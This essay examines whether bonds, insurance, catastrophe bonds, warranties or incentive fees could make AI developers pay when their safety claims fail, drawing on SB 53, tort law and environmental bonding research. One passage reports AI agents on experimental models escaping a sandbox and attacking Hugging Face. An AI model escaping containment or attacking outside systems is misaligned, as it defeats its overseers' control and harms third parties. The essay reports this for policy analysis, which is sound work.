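# Could bonds, warranties or incentive fees make AI developers pay when their safety claims fail?

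## What a safety claim is and who pays today when it fails

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety claims, which are statements about how safe those models are. A developer may claim that a model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, or that a filter stops nearly all attempts at misuse. Governments, customers and the public mostly have to trust these claims, since few of them can test the model themselves. If a claim is false, the developer may lose some reputation, but as of December 2026 it seldom owes anyone a definite sum of money.

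Several researchers and lawyers want to change that with financial tools from other trades. For example, builders post bonds that pay out if they abandon a job, and defense contractors earn more or less profit depending on results. The researchers and lawyers hope that a developer with money at stake will check a claim more carefully before making it. Whether this works depends largely on who loses money when the claim fails, and the tools differ on this more than their names suggest.

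### What developers claim

Some safety claims are about what a model cannot do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer would support such a claim. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists ways the model could help cause a catastrophe. The testers then design proxy tasks that any model able to carry out the real plans could also do. The developer trains the model on these tasks and, if it still fails, argues that it could not carry out the real plans. The paper acknowledges that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer must also show that its testers are roughly as inventive as real attackers.

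Claims of this kind get harder to make as models improve. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The developer's claim is then about the safeguards rather than the model itself. These include training the model to refuse and running software that screens its answers. A safeguard's performance can be measured, but the result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In developers' own figures, collected in the report, one common attack succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts. The share of attacks a safeguard blocks therefore means little unless the developer also states how many attempts it allowed.

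A safety case is more ambitious: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six British industries already use them. In the version that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI, the developer breaks "this will not cause a catastrophe" into concrete statements, such as "the model's weights will not leave the server" (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). It then argues for each statement in one of four ways:

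- The model is unable to do the harm.
- Control measures would stop it.
- The model is trustworthy enough not to try.
- Credible AI advisers vouch for it.

The conclusion of a safety case is a probability, such as a chance of catastrophe below 0.1 percent over a fixed period. Neither one disaster nor a year without one would strictly prove whether that figure was right. Anyone who wants to tie payments to a safety case will probably have to use one of the narrower claims within it.

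Two claims from 2026 show the difference. Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, and the evaluation group METR later accepted this estimate with large reservations. OpenAI's assurances were more concrete. It had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. This was a clear-cut failure of the sandbox that an outsider could see, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the assurances were misleading and that OpenAI had missed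 or ignored earlier signs of escape.

### Who ends up poorer

Suppose a developer promises a government buyer that a safeguard blocks at least 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and $100 million falls due if independent tests show that it blocks fewer. (These figures are invented.) The event that makes the money fall due, here the test result, is called the trigger. Instruments differ in whose $100 million is at stake.

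A performance bond involves three parties. The developer pays a fee to a surety, usually an insurance company, and the surety guarantees the developer's promise to the protected party, here the government. If the safeguard fails the test, the surety pays the government $100 million. The developer must then repay the surety, as it agreed to do when it bought the bond, so it loses the $100 million as well as the fee. The surety loses money only if the developer cannot repay, which is why sureties study a firm's finances before issuing a bond and may ask for collateral.

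Insurance lacks the last step, because an insurer normally cannot recover a claim payment from its own customer. The developer pays a premium, and the insurer bears the loss apart from any deductible. Over the years, premiums spread that loss across all the insurer's customers, including careful ones. A liability policy also pays only what the developer legally owes, so it does little for victims where the law makes nobody liable.

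A catastrophe bond works very differently from a performance bond. Investors put up, for example, $100 million, which a specially created company holds in safe assets. They collect high interest, paid for by the bond's sponsor, which might be the developer or its insurer. If no disaster meets the bond's trigger before it expires, the investors get their money back. If one does, they lose some or all of it to whomever the contract names. The loss therefore falls on investors, who may have no connection to the developer. A developer that sponsors the bond loses only the interest, which it owes whether or not disaster strikes.

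A warranty is a seller's promise about its product. If the promise proves false, the seller must repair the product, replace it or pay the buyer. An AI developer that pays under a warranty pays the buyer directly, from its own money. But a warranty protects only the buyer, often only up to a cap in the contract. If someone uses a model to break into the network of a hospital that never bought it, the hospital gets nothing under the warranty.

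A buyer that covers a developer's costs and pays a fee on top can tie that fee to results. An incentive fee follows a formula. For example, the developer might earn $10 million if its safeguard blocks 99 percent of attacks and $2 million less for each percentage point below that, so it would earn $4 million at 96 percent. With an award fee, the buyer's officials judge the work and decide how much of the $10 million to grant. Under either type, a developer that falls short loses profit it could have earned, and if its costs are covered, it can lose no more than the fee.

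Regulators use the term financial assurance for any proof, required in advance, that a firm can pay for future harm. The proof can be a bond, an insurance policy, a trust fund that the firm fills beforehand, or a letter of credit, under which a bank pays on demand and then collects from the firm. The loosest form is a balance-sheet test, in which the regulator accepts the firm's accounts as proof without requiring anyone to set money aside.

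### Moral hazard and the judgment-proof problem

The party that bears a loss is the one with a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose that $5 million of extra testing would cut the chance of the $100 million payment from 10 percent to 2 percent. A developer that bears the payment itself saves $8 million on average by spending $5 million, so it runs the tests. A fully insured developer whose premium stays the same either way would spend the $5 million and save nothing, so it has a financial reason to skip them. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to reduce it with deductibles, inspections and lower premiums for careful customers, but inspections and discounts work only if the insurer can tell which customers are careful.

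A firm can also lack a reason to take care because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. The part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removes the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than it saves the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that damages awarded in lawsuits give a company no financial reason to guard against harms bigger than it could ever pay for.

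Insurance can pay for losses that the developer can't afford, but it creates moral hazard. A performance bond limits moral hazard by requiring the developer to repay the surety, but a bankrupt developer repays little or nothing. For losses beyond the developer's own wealth, a performance bond therefore works much like insurance, and a surety that anticipates this will demand collateral or refuse to issue the bond.

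### What a failed claim costs now

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the American law that deals most directly with safety claims. It covers frontier developers, those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether it does.

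A large developer that breaks these rules owes at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That sum is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty, and 0.1 percent of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 uses as one mark of a catastrophe. Smaller frontier developers are also subject to the ban on false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest, reasonable claim can prove badly wrong without the developer owing a penalty under this law. A bond or warranty could require payment even if the developer acted in good faith.

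Legislators amended SB 53 to lower the maximum penalty from $10 million and add the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, has described it as a transparency law, in contrast to SB 1047, an earlier bill that focused more on liability and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think California was right to emphasize transparency, because they expect reports of risks and incidents to improve safety more than larger payouts would.

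State officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If no harm has occurred, a developer must report only if its model deceives it in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

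Bonta went to court anyway, on November 16, 2026. The complaint's cover cites older California laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. OpenAI replied that every major lab has met the same problem and that the suit singles it out (quoted in Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Florida's attorney general had filed a similar suit in June. If California wins, OpenAI could lose money over what it said about its own testing, but a court will set the amount long after the event, and civil penalties would not go to Hugging Face.

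An earlier consumer-protection case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made a serious false statement. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to explain to customers how it calculates such figures and to warn them about the product's risks. It paid no penalty, even though this was about as precise a claim as a developer is likely to make and the buyers relied on it to care for patients.

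Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case that looks prescient, in which a model under evaluation writes a computer worm that escapes a flawed test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer would plausibly be liable, but were much less sure about other situations. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a "product", which keeps it outside the stricter rules for defective goods. Judges may also excuse the developer if they decide that a criminal's misuse of a model was unforeseeable. Victims may never find out that AI played a part in their loss, and those who do can wait years for a judgment.

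A bond would be forfeited if a safety claim proved false, whereas a tort plaintiff has to prove harm and, in most cases, carelessness. A developer therefore owes nothing in tort for a false claim that injures nobody, but may have to pay despite a true claim if it was careless in some other way. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers who publicly acknowledge possible misuse become easier to sue, because the acknowledgment tends to show that the misuse was foreseeable.

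The Trump administration has nonetheless relied heavily on liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9 the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify what would happen to those that didn't. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who must pay for the acts of a rogue agent, or on how careful a developer has to be. There is a reasonable case for preferring liability to rules, mainly that courts can judge each accident on its facts while regulators struggle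 to keep up. But a developer cannot price a risk that no court has defined, and the judgment-proof problem remains however the courts rule. A broader federal bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic support, was still before Congress in mid-November.

The administration's other instrument is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino reported its signing at the end of September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some. By December 31 each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety," in the White House's words (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges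 remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An outside auditor could in time provide what every instrument above needs, a finding by someone other than the developer that a claim has failed. So far, the published commitments attach no payment to such a finding.

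## The case for making developers post a bond before release

To post a bond, a developer would put up money before releasing a model, or have a surety guarantee it, and would lose the money if a stated safety claim proved false. The idea comes mainly from environmental economics, where a few writers began asking in the late 1980s how a government should treat an activity that nobody had tried before.

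### Bonds for activities without a track record

Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many of them. In *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, Perrings (1989) considered a firm launching something with no history. The only information about its harms comes from research before the launch, and the firm has little reason to look hard for costs that will fall on other people. Perrings worried about "Thalidomide-type" surprises, a reference to the sedative that caused birth defects.

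Perrings proposes a bond that an environmental authority sets and then adjusts as its two parts change. The first part is the expected harm from the aspects of the activity that have precedents, meaning each possible harm weighted by its probability. The authority has no probabilities for the new aspects, so the second part is what Perrings calls the focus loss, roughly the worst outcome that would not come as a great surprise. His shorter paper, *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, treats a large first bond as a starting point, which the authority can lower as research rules out the feared outcomes.

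In Perrings's model, the authority keeps the interest on the bond, and losing that interest gives the firm a reason to fund research. If the bond is $1 billion and the interest rate is 5 percent, the bond costs the firm $50 million a year. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later examples.) If a $10 million study would lead the authority to halve the bond, it would save the firm $25 million a year. The firm keeps funding research until spending another dollar would cut the bond's expected cost by only a dollar. The authority spends the interest on public research, so the most research goes to the dangers that are feared most.

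The bond also affects when the firm launches. If the product would earn $30 million a year beyond a normal return on capital, the firm will wait while the bond costs $50 million and launch once research lowers that cost to $25 million. The authority can therefore use the bond to delay a launch without banning it.

Perrings concedes that firms' own research tends to play down harm, because favorable results lower the bond. An authority that accepted such studies uncritically would give up the bond's protection and get little in return. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so the same problem would arise with them. This is a good reason to let only outside testers' results reduce a bond.

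Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a stricter version. The firm deposits a sum equal to the current best estimate of the largest harm it could do into an interest-bearing escrow account. It gets the money back, with part of the interest, only if it proves that the harm has not happened or will not happen. If the harm happens, the money pays for repairs and compensates the injured.

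Both schemes shift the burden of proof to the firm, so the firm loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In its suit against OpenAI, California has to persuade a court that the company misled the public, and OpenAI keeps its money until then. Under the 1990 scheme, the firm has to show that its product is safe, and its deposit stays in escrow until it does. The 1989 version is less strict, because a firm that cannot yet show its product is safe pays another year's interest and may still launch.

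Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, think it is wrong to make regulators prove that a new hazard is harmful. Many scientific studies of pollution can show only that harm is probable, and in a criminal trial it does little good to show an 80 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. A regulator held to a similar standard will often fail even when harm is likely. Costanza and Cornwell also prefer a bond to liability after the event because a firm faces the cost of a bond while it is still deciding what to do.

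Two years later, Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested the idea with a computer game in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for damage afterwards, and a random factor changed how much they paid for the same waste. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond, paid up front and partly refundable. Players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. Cornwell and Costanza called the results preliminary. The bond also always came second, so players may have done better because they had practised.

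Nanotechnology is the closest precedent for AI, because it was a new technology whose risks were largely unknown when products went on sale. The law professor Albert Lin wanted anyone selling a product with free nanomaterials (tiny particles not fixed inside something else) to post a dated bond covering the damage that each year's operations might cause. Technology Law Source's *Review Size Matters Regulating Nanotechnology Harvard Environmental Law Review* (2007) reports that Lin called this the most important part of his plan. He rejected a partly government-funded scheme with a liability cap, like the one that covers American nuclear power, because it would move costs onto the government or the victims. His bond would shift less of the burden of proof to the firm than an escrow account that returns the money only if the firm proves it should. The seller would have to show in advance that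 it could pay for damage, but someone might still have to prove that the product caused an injury.

Bonding is appealing for such technologies because it avoids a choice between two bad rules. Requiring regulators to prove danger before acting lets some harmful products through, while requiring firms to prove safety before selling keeps some harmless and useful ones off the market. A bond lets a firm that believes its product is safe go ahead by putting its own money at risk. The firm can then act on knowledge the regulator lacks, but a firm that is bluffing about safety must risk its money too.

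### A bond on an AI safety claim

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors safety cases partly because they require developers to show that a model is safe, rather than leaving regulators to find its failures afterwards. It adds that governments will need the expertise to judge what developers submit. But a safety case alone doesn't put any of the developer's money at risk, as a bond would.

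Published proposals for a developer to post a bond on a specific safety claim are hard to find. The nearest is AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which describes a catastrophe bond, so most of the money at risk would belong to outside investors. The following design is therefore an illustration put together from the environmental schemes, and none of their designers has endorsed it.

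1. The developer makes a claim narrow enough to test. For example, an outside laboratory will submit 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, with up to ten attempts at each, and the safeguard will block at least 99 percent of the requests. The regulator sets the minimum standard, because a developer with money at risk would otherwise promise as little as it could.
2. The developer puts up $1 billion, in cash or safe securities or through a surety's guarantee.
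3. A trustee with no interest in the outcome holds the money or the guarantee. The regulator can call for payment, but the money goes to a fund for victims and independent safety research, and none of it reaches the regulator's own budget.
4. The trigger is a result below 98.7 percent in the laboratory's test. The gap between that and 99 percent allows for bad luck.
5. The bond runs for two years after release. The laboratory repeats the test every six months, using the newest methods of attack.
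6. The developer gets half the money back after a year of passed tests and the rest after the second year. If it refuses a test, it gets nothing back until it agrees to one.

This design splits the burden of proof. The developer has to pass tests to recover its money, and the regulator can take the money only if a test is failed. If the laboratory cannot reach a result, the trustee keeps holding the money and the developer keeps bearing the cost of having it tied up. The regulator could also follow Perrings and adjust the size of the bond as knowledge changes, raising it if researchers discover a new kind of attack and lowering it once the developer's system has withstood the known ones.

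The developer forfeits this bond if its model fails a test, whereas the environmental bonds pay for damage. The developer can therefore lose the money before anybody has been hurt, which matters for prevention. But a model that passes every test could still contribute to a disaster that the bond doesn't cover.

### How much has to be at stake

Suppose that the extra testing and repair needed to make the safeguard reliable cost $40 million, and that they cut the chance that the claim is false from 5 percent to 1 percent. A developer that cares only about money will pay for them if

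(fall in the chance of failure) × (what the developer loses if the claim fails) > (cost of care).

Care costs the developer $40 million and lowers the chance of a loss by 4 percentage points, so it breaks even when $1 billion is at stake. It saves the developer an average of $20 million with $500 million at stake, and $80 million with $2 billion at stake. Under California's SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million, the same care would save $40,000, a thousandth of what it costs.

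The bond only has to cover the gap between what a developer would already lose if its safety claim failed and the total loss needed to make it take care. If that total is $1 billion, and the developer would already lose $400 million in customers and legal damages, the bond has to be $600 million. The total has to be larger if some failures go undetected. If testers notice only half of them, the developer needs $2 billion at risk to have the same incentive.

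Lawsuits alone may never put enough at stake if the developer is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a party that can spend an amount *x* on care to lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. But a party whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so if it is risk-neutral, it minimizes *x* + *p(x)y* instead. Each dollar of care saves it less, so it takes less care, and below some level of assets it takes none.

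Such parties are also too willing to take up risky activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

A bond on a safety claim can avoid part of this problem, because a claim can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose one false claim in a hundred leads to a disaster that costs $200 billion. The $40 million of care then cuts the chance of disaster from 0.05 percent to 0.01 percent, which is worth $80 million to society. A developer worth $10 billion that fears only the lawsuits after a disaster would save an expected $4 million by taking care, so it doesn't spend the $40 million. A bond that pays out whenever the claim fails is at risk a hundred times as often, and a little over $1 billion is enough to make care worthwhile for the developer. This is a strong argument for tying money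 to claims rather than to catastrophes, provided that the tests catch most of the false claims.

Shavell also found that parties with limited assets take more care under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless, than under strict liability, where they pay whenever they cause harm. Under negligence, proper care removes the threat of payment. A bond could work the same way if any developer that had taken agreed precautions kept its money. In the example, a careless developer would face a 5 percent chance of losing the bond and a careful one would face none, so $800 million would be enough instead of $1 billion. But the parties would then have to argue about what counted as careful, which they avoid if the bond depends on a test result.

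### What a bond can do when the firm is too small

No bond can make a firm lose more than it owns. If a developer has $600 million, a promise to forfeit $1 billion is worth $600 million at most. A bond can still help in two ways.

Cash that a developer posts as a bond with a trustee remains available whatever happens to the rest of the firm. Without a bond, the developer might release a model and then spend its cash on chips, pay it out to shareholders or pledge it to lenders before anyone discovers that a safety claim was false. Its owners might also put the model in a subsidiary with hardly any money.

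A cash bond of this kind resembles the minimum asset requirement in a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). In that model, the requirement keeps out the parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes any care. Compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but moral hazard may make the asset requirement better when they can't. Outsiders will probably struggle to tell how carefully an AI developer has tested its model, so this result favors bonds.

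The other way is to bring in a surety, which has reason to choose its clients and set its fees carefully because its own money is at risk. Suppose a surety guarantees the full $1 billion for the developer with $600 million, without taking collateral. If the claim fails, the surety pays $1 billion, recovers $600 million from the developer and loses $400 million. Taking care saves the developer 4 percent of $600 million, or $24 million, which is too little to justify spending $40 million. But the surety's expected loss is $20 million if the developer is careless and $4 million if it is careful, so a surety that can tell the difference could charge the careful developer $16 million less. That discount raises the developer's saving from taking care to $40 million, the same incentive that a firm rich enough to cover the whole bond would have.

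If the surety cannot tell the difference, it will charge both developers the same fee, and the incentive stays at $24 million. It might then demand collateral, which again requires the developer to have assets, or turn the developer away. Supporters of bonding see some value even in a refusal, because the public learns something about a promise when no surety will back it at a price the developer can afford. That is fair, but a surety may also refuse simply because it has never seen such a risk before.

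Few developers would buy such a guarantee voluntarily. Shavell pointed out in a 1986 paper that if someone with $30,000 insured against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. Likewise, a developer with $600 million would be paying a surety partly to cover $400 million that it could never lose. A law, or a buyer with enough bargaining power, would have to require the bond as a condition of release or sale.

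### Tied-up capital

A large bond locks up money that the developer could put to better use. Costanza and Cornwell expect the cost to be minimal on average, because the firm loses only the difference between the interest on the bond and what the money could have earned elsewhere. That seems too optimistic for a fast-growing AI company. If the money earns 4 percent with the trustee but would have earned 15 percent in the business, a $1 billion bond costs $110 million in its first year. If half the bond is then returned, the second year costs $55 million. The total of $165 million is about four times the cost of the care that the bond was meant to encourage.

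A developer could reduce this cost by paying a surety to guarantee the bond. In 1992 Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1 to 5 percent of the bond, or $10 million to $50 million for a $1 billion bond. Those rates were for familiar work such as construction. A surety would probably charge more to guarantee an unfamiliar promise about an AI model, or require collateral, which would again tie up the developer's capital.

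They also accept that bonds favor large firms, and call this "exactly the desired effect", since a firm that cannot pay for the damage it might do should not pass the risk on to the public. Small firms could post a bond jointly, or switch to safer activities that need a smaller one. This argument is persuasive for a small company with a dangerous model, but less so for a careful newcomer that a bond would keep out of the market, to the benefit of established rivals. A $1 billion bond equals two years of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties. A regulator could limit this effect on competition by requiring bonds only for models that need a safeguard.

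The strength of the objection depends mostly on the size of the bond. Costanza and Perrings would set it at the largest plausible harm. For the $200 billion disaster in the example above, with the same gap of 11 percentage points, the bond would cost $22 billion a year, and it's doubtful that any developer could post $200 billion. Shavell concludes in the 2005 paper that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. If a regulator sets the requirement slightly below the full harm, the additional firms it lets in still have almost that much at stake, so their incentives are nearly right. Some of them have valuable work to do, so society gains by admitting them.

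It therefore makes more sense to choose the smallest sum that satisfies the deterrence condition, which in the example is just over $1 billion. But $1 billion would do little for the victims of a $200 billion disaster. A bond that is too small also fails to deter. Costanza and Cornwell mention mining companies that found it cheaper to forfeit their bonds than to restore the land. Even so, James Boyd reviewed American financial assurance rules for environmental damage and judged that, on the whole, they had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery.

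### Wrongful seizure

A developer could also lose its bond even though its claim was true. The regulator might be under political pressure to punish someone, the laboratory might make a mistake, or the developer might be unlucky.

Wrongful seizures work mainly as a tax on releasing a model, and honest developers pay most of it. If the regulator wrongly takes one in ten of the bonds on claims that are true, a careful developer loses its $1 billion bond with a probability of 10.9 percent, and a careless one with a probability of 14.5 percent. Care still saves $36 million on average, compared with $40 million under a regulator that makes no mistakes, so the incentive has hardly weakened. But the careful developer now expects to lose $99 million to wrongful seizure, whatever precautions it takes.

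Good test design can remove much of the bad luck. Suppose a safeguard blocks exactly 99 percent of requests over the long run, as its developer promised. In a test of 10,000 requests, it would still score below 99 percent nearly half the time by chance, so setting the trigger at 99 percent would be unfair. It would score below the 98.7 percent trigger in the design above in fewer than one test in 500. That calculation assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one method of attack may defeat the safeguard on hundreds of requests at once, so the regulator would need a wider margin or a rule on how many times a single method counts.

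To address bias, Costanza and Cornwell see a case for an independent agency to administer the bonds, and want a quasi-judicial body to settle refund disputes using the latest independent science. They would leave the burden of proof on the firm. That seems reasonable for a refund, because a developer that has to wait only loses the use of its money for a while. Forfeiture is permanent, so the regulator should have to produce the failed test before a developer forfeits its bond. The developer should also be able to demand a second test from another laboratory before the trustee pays anyone.

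A surety provides a further check because it has to pay first and will want evidence that the safety claim failed. But it has the same motive to dispute a valid demand, and the fund for victims gets nothing during the dispute. A deadline for deciding disputes would limit the delay, as would requiring the surety to pay the disputed sum to the trustee while the case is open.

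## The case for catastrophe bonds and mandatory insurance

A surety adds little to what a developer can pay, because it will demand collateral or turn the developer away. Several writers would therefore bring in outsiders with more money, either investors who buy catastrophe bonds or insurers whose cover developers must carry by law. They expect victims to be paid even if the developer goes bankrupt, and they expect developers to take more care because outsiders would charge reckless ones more. Payment to victims is fairly secure, up to the amount of the cover. The incentive to take care depends on whether outsiders can tell careful developers from careless ones, since developers would no longer bear most of the loss themselves.

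### A bond priced by a safety index

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil made the main proposal for AI catastrophe bonds in their January 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. Under their proposal, the developer sponsors the bond. It sets up a special-purpose vehicle to hold the investors' money and pays them yearly interest, known as the coupon. Because the vehicle already holds the money when a disaster happens, nobody has to collect it from a developer that the disaster may have ruined.

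The coupon has a base rate and a surcharge that moves with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices that would work like a credit rating. No such index exists yet, but Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or a standards body could build one from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would also have to publish risk measurements and let in outside auditors, because few investors would buy the bonds otherwise.

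Their arithmetic starts from a guess that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Investors want to earn well above their expected loss when a risk is hard to estimate, so the developer pays that 2 percent plus a "risk multiple" of four to six times as much:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

Multiples on past catastrophe bonds have ranged from roughly two to five, with higher multiples for new or poorly modeled risks. Reti and Weil suppose that five large developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The combined $50 million would support about $350 million of cover at a coupon of 14 percent, or $500 million at 10 percent. They call this a floor and expect the market to grow.

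This protection is expensive because, at these rates, a developer pays coupons equal to its full cover within seven to ten years. If it put the same money into a trust fund, it would still own the money at the end, but the fund would be nearly empty if disaster struck in the first year. A catastrophe bond is therefore worth its price mainly to someone who needs the whole sum available from the start.

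Reti would probably benefit if the idea caught on. He is co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston who advises legislators on AI liability.

### Triggers that the developer writes

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar instrument for harm from today's AI systems, setting aside arguments about extinction. Each developer would choose its bond's trigger, meaning which bad outcome the bond covers and how bad it must be before the bond pays. They reason that if developers can't foresee everything their systems might do, no regulator can keep a list of triggers current. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of its trigger. A neutral body would assign the auditors in rotation, so that developers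 couldn't pick lenient ones. Investors would then demand a higher yield, or refuse to buy, if a trigger was too lenient, too narrow or too vague.

A formal model supports the proposal. An investor with one unit of money chooses between a safe asset, which returns *r* for certain, and the bond. The AI system will have some impact *Z* on the world, with negative numbers meaning harm. Nobody knows the true odds, so the model uses what investors believe: that *Z* follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean *μ* and spread *s*. If *Z* turns out at or below a threshold *τ*, investors lose everything, and otherwise they receive *R*. They therefore believe that they will lose their money with probability

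*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*)).

The investor dislikes risk and gets utility 1 − e^(−*aw*) from wealth *w*, where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike. In a competitive market, investors buy or sell until the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*).

Solving for the extra return that the bond must offer gives

*R* − *r* = (1/*a*) ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*e^(*ar*))].

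If *p* is at least e^(−*ar*), no return is high enough to sell the bond. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that otherwise a developer can pay investors less if it makes its system more beneficial on average, which raises *μ*. They conclude that it can also pay less if it makes its system easier to understand, which lowers *s*, as long as investors expect an outcome better than the threshold.

In an invented example, *r* is 1.04, *a* is 1, *μ* is 10, *s* is 10 and *τ* is −30. Investors then see a 1.8 percent chance of losing their money and want a return 3.4 percentage points above the safe return. If safety work raises *μ* to 20, the chance of loss falls to 0.7 percent and the extra return to 1.2 points. With *μ* still at 10, disclosure that narrows *s* from 10 to 8 has the same effect.

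But the developer can get the same discount by moving the threshold from −30 to −40 and leaving its system unchanged. Investors lose money only when the trigger fires, so they will accept a low yield on a bond whose trigger never fires. The equation therefore casts doubt on the hope that investors will punish weak triggers. They may well charge more for a vague trigger, since they could lose money in a dispute over its meaning, but a narrow, remote trigger makes the bond safer to own. Auditors could give such a bond a poor rating, as Papyshev and colleagues intend, but investors who read the contract would still buy it and bid the yield back down.

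This is a serious flaw in letting developers write their own triggers, but not in catastrophe bonds themselves. The trigger should be written by someone who wants the bond to pay when people are hurt, such as a regulator or a body representing likely victims. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license. That requirement would achieve little unless the regulator also approved the trigger.

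The model also leaves out the developer's decision. It shows that a developer with a safer system pays a lower yield, but doesn't compare that saving with the cost of safety work or the profit from releasing a system early.

### Paying a coupon or bearing a loss

Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year in coupons on a catastrophe bond that provides $100 million of cover. If a disaster triggers the bond, the developer owes nothing beyond the coupons, whereas under a performance bond of the same size it would owe the surety $100 million. The catastrophe bond may even reduce the developer's own losses from the disaster, if the payout goes to victims the developer would otherwise have to compensate.

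The developer still has other reasons to avoid a disaster, including lost customers, lawsuits for damage above the cover and a higher price for its next bond. But the catastrophe bond adds to its incentive only through the coupon, and the strength of that added incentive depends on how closely the coupon tracks the developer's conduct.

A bond of the size that Reti and Weil propose to start with would have little effect on when a developer releases its models. If safer conduct lowers the coupon by two percentage points, the developer saves $2 million a year on $100 million of cover. Suppose the safer conduct includes more testing, which delays a model expected to earn $1 billion a year in profit. Each day of delay costs about $2.7 million, so a year's saving pays for about 18 hours. Even cutting the coupon to zero would save $10 million a year, which pays for less than four days. The developer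 would need more than $4 billion of cover for one year's two-point discount to pay for a month's delay.

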